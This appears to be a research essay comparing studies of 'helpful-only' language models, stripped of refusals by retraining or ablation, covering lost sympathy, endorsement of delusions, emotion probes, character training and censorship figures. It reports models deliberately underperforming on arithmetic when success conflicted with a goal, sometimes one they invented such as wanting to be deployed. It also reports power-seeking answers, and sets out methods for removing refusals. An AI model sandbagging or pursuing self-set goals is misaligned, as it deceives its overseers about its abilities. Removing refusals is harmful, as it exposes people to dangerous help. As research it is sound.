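Another test measured sympathy by having the user describe a hardship, such as a breakup or a bereavement, and then ask about something unrelated. Ordinary models almost always expressed sympathy as well as answering. Many of the helpful-only models answered without mentioning the hardship. A system prompt that emphasised empathy and compassion restored some of the sympathy.

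Khursheed and colleagues conclude that helpful-only training makes models less warm. Taken with the results on delusions, this means that, surprisingly, models endorsed beliefs they should have questioned but offered less comfort to people who needed it. "Cheerleader" is a misleading word for such a model because it suggests enthusiasm as well as approval. Under the definition used here, endorsing a delusion counts as encouragement even if the tone is flat.

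Ordinary models can affirm users without endorsing their delusions. In *DelusionEval* (2026), which measures chatbot behaviours linked to delusions, GPT-5.4 had a rate of 61.7% for positive affirmation but only 1.2% for endorsing a delusion. Helpful-only models suggest that a model can also endorse a delusion without being affirming.

Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic. But a chatbot can be sycophantic on their scale without being warm. Its items for uncritical agreement cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed with the user's points and questioned the user's assumptions. A model that merely stopped questioning people would score higher on agreement without becoming more flattering or excited.

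Warmth does not seem to explain why the helpful-only models validated delusions. *Emergent Sycophancy*, a small experiment posted on a forum, extended the Oxford warmth study to conversations with a simulated user who became increasingly deluded. Training on warm answers made the model handle these conversations worse, and training on cold ones made it handle them better. On this evidence, the helpful-only models, which were cooler, should have been less likely to validate delusions. However, the experiment used only nine conversation scripts, and its author found the transcripts more alike than the scores suggested.

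The models may have learned to take each message at face value, which could explain both the missing sympathy and the validated delusions. If a bereaved user asks for a pasta recipe, such a model supplies it without offering sympathy. If a user says a machine has chosen them as its prophet and asks what to do next, the model suggests a next step, which treats the delusion as true. Neither reply requires a tendency to please the user. Judges would then mistake a failure to look beyond the request for endorsement, and they would need to score explicit praise separately to tell the two apart.

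### Emotion readings during harmful answers

A model might reply calmly while its activations represent a different emotion. Khursheed and colleagues looked for this in their 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models. They had the original model write short stories about different emotions, then used its activations to build a probe for each emotion. The retrained models answered pairs of questions that differed only in whether the user added a harmful purpose. In one pair, both versions asked which common houseplants are toxic if eaten, and the harmful version added that the user planned to slip some into a roommate's food.

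Readings for "guilty" and "desperate" were higher in harmful answers than in harmless ones, and readings for "happy" and "calm" were lower. The negative readings were still generally lower than the reading for calm, so the researchers found no sign of strong hidden distress. The measurements broadly matched the even tone of the replies.

The lower "happy" reading is evidence against the idea that these models enjoy helping with a bad plan, even if "enjoy" means only that their activations resemble those for happy stories. It also distinguishes them from the models in the earlier steering experiment, which became more sycophantic when the experimenters added directions for happiness, love and pride. However, these measurements come from answers to harmful questions, and the readings might differ when the models validate a delusion. Applying the same probes to conversations about delusions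 would show whether positive emotion accompanies endorsement.

### Training in a consistent character

If retraining causes trouble by leaving the model with a confused or malicious character, giving it a better one should help. Khursheed and colleagues tried this with a method based on character training. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a humorous, a loving and a sycophantic one. They then trained small models to answer in character and to reflect on that character in their own words.

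Their method mostly changes a model's manner. When a user asked where to buy steroids, versions of a Llama model with different characters all declined, one sarcastically, another poetically and another protectively, so character can vary while refusal stays the same. Khursheed and colleagues tried to keep compliance the same while improving the character.

Researchers wrote a constitution describing how a helpful-only assistant should behave and see itself, and added conversations about it to the training. In one version, they also trained the models on invented documents based on the constitution. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests but were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were more likely to refuse when a system prompt told them to. The Qwen versions also gave fewer censored answers about Chinese politics.

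The version trained on documents usually described itself the way the constitution did. When asked how it felt about a harmful answer, it very rarely expressed regret and instead denied having feelings or ethical qualms. It wasn't fully consistent, because the Haiku version often said that its training had made it helpful, honest and harmless.

The remedy could have hidden the misalignment without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code whose misalignment seemed reduced in standard tests but reappeared under harmless system prompts, such as one asking for a direct, honest assistant. To check for this, Khursheed and colleagues gave their models a harmful request, then asked them questions about seeking power. The version trained on documents became slightly more misaligned after a harmful answer but remained much less misaligned than other helpful-only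 models. Informal searches for other triggers found none that worked consistently.

This check also resembles the test proposed earlier for whether a model takes on an accomplice's character after reading its own harmful answer. The small rise suggests that a model's earlier compliance can influence its later answers, but only slightly if the model has a well-trained character. The questions were about power-seeking, so the check does not show whether the model would become more encouraging.

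The remedy did not stop the models from validating delusions, even though part of the training was meant to. This is a problem for the third explanation, that the models endorsed delusions because they had taken on a bad or incoherent character. If that were so, a more coherent, less misaligned character should have reduced the endorsement along with the regret and the malice. The endorsement seems to have a partly separate cause.

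A defender of the third explanation could reply that the new character still complied with every request, and that a constitution for such a character may imply agreement with every belief, regardless of what it contains about delusions. Researchers could test this by applying the same constitution without the compliance training and checking whether the model validates delusions. They could also train a model on a character that complies with every request but is known for blunt disagreement. If that model still validated delusions, the character would be a poor explanation.

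Training on the documents gave the models a more consistent character but did not make them neutral tools. They more often deliberately underperformed on simple arithmetic when doing well would conflict with a goal in their instructions. Sometimes they did so without an assigned goal, after inventing one, such as a wish to be deployed.

### Direct editing compared with retraining

The forum commenter found ablation "quite surgical", and the ablated models largely kept their original propensities. They still sometimes refused, though, and getting full compliance usually required training, which is what produced misalignment.

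Khursheed and colleagues' ablated Qwen3.5 seems to contradict this, since it validated delusions and showed some misalignment. The delusions may not be a real conflict, because if the original Qwen3.5 already validated them, ablation would have preserved that tendency too. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, an unaltered Qwen was among the small models that confirmed delusions in more than half of turns. Unaltered Qwen3.5 models look more restrained in *DelusionEval*, where they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas at rates of 10.5% to 24.5%, depending on the model's size and settings. Neither study tested the 35-billion-parameter version.

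The misalignment is harder to reconcile. The two ablated models may have lost different amounts of refusal, because the reply describes models that still refused at times. Ablated models can vary a great deal, so the label alone doesn't show how much refusal remains. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* reports that harmful requests succeeded 14.5% of the time with one original model, 55.5% with the researchers' own ablated copy and 82.5% with a copy that someone else had published. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, ablation eliminated refusals on one set of harmful requests in OLMo and Qwen but only reduced them from 90% to 47.5% in Llama.

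An edit can also look more precise than it is because of how its maker checks it. A common check compares how likely the original and edited models are to produce each word on ordinary prompts. *What Abliteration Actually Costs and Why KL Won't Tell You*, the forum study that found more falsehoods in an ablated Qwen, reports that this model passed such a check with hardly any measurable change, but the prompts did not include the questions where its answers had changed. Checking an edited model only on recipes and homework could similarly miss a new tendency to encourage users.

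The most useful figures for comparing the two routes concern political censorship. Qwen models learn to avoid or slant answers about topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. In the forum discussion, one of the researchers reported the share of such questions that each model either refused or answered from the party's point of view, and the share that it answered from that point of view. The difference between the two is the share it refused.

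| Model | Reasoning before answering | Refused | Answered from the party's point of view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3.5 | Yes | 21.0% | 72.5% |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | Yes | 0.0% | 96.5% |
| Original Qwen3.5 | No | 20.0% | 79.5% |
| Ablated Qwen3.5 | No | 0.0% | 91.5% |
| Jinx | Yes | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Jinx | No | 6.0% | 61.0% |

Ablation removed the refusals, but most of the answers that replaced them were slanted rather than neutral. To check whether ablation did more than uncover an existing slant, we can apply the sceptic's formula from earlier to slanted answers instead of encouraging ones. With reasoning, the original Qwen3.5 slanted 72.5 of every 79 answers it gave, or 91.8%. If ablation had only removed refusals, about 91.8% of the ablated model's answers should also have been slanted, but 96.5% were. Without reasoning, the formula predicted 99.4%, and the actual figure was 91.5%.

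The predictions are fairly close and miss in opposite directions, so there is little sign that ablation added a slant. This assumes that if the original model had answered the questions it refused, it would have slanted those answers about as often as the ones it gave. The evidence also concerns political slant, not flattery of users. Still, it is a direct example of an edited model showing a disposition that its refusals had partly hidden, and it supports the reply's claim that ablation preserves propensities.

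Retraining did more to change the answers themselves. Khursheed and colleagues trained Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, using only English data that contained nothing about Chinese politics. The models still gave fewer censored answers and, in some cases, fewer slanted ones. Jinx's lower figures are consistent with this, but Jinx comes from an older Qwen model that may have been less slanted to begin with.

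Ablation still has side effects. Fafuła found that ablated models became more optimistic about share prices. Retraining can replace a model's manner with that of its training answers, while ablation leaves most of the original manner in place but changes it in ways that are harder to predict. A direct comparison would start from one original model, remove refusal by each method until both versions complied equally often, and score endorsement, praise and sympathy separately.

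### How the explanations fare

Validation of delusions without warmth fits part of the first explanation well. Refusing a request and questioning a belief are both ways of resisting the user, so removing one could weaken the other. A model retrained not to refuse harmful requests could learn to object less in general, because someone who never objects to a harmful request probably doesn't object to much else. This could happen even if the refusal direction didn't overlap with a direction for caution. But the first explanation also holds that caution normally restrains an eagerness to please. If so, losing caution should have made the models more eager to please, but many of the helpful-only models became less warm.

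The second explanation, that removing refusal only exposes an existing wish to please, fits ablated models better than retrained ones. If it were true of the retrained models, they should have remained as sympathetic as before, and Haiku should not have become much more likely to validate delusions. For ablated models, the censorship figures follow the pattern the explanation predicts. The loss of warmth was found after helpful-only training, which ablation does not involve, so an ablated chat model could keep all the friendliness of the original.

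The misalignment, the greater effect of enthusiastic training answers, and the success of character training in reducing malice and regret all support the third explanation. It explains the endorsement of delusions less well. The regret also suggests that many retrained models had not taken on a stable new character, since they gave harmful answers in one turn and disowned them in the next.

The view that there is little to explain remains plausible for the ablated Qwen, because the original model may have validated delusions too. It is much less plausible for the retrained models, because the harmless control rules out ordinary retraining as the cause of the misalignment and the original Haiku rarely confirmed delusions.

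These differences suggest that a model with a "bubbly persona" is most likely either an ablated copy of a chat model that was already bubbly or a model whose maker trained it on enthusiastic answers.
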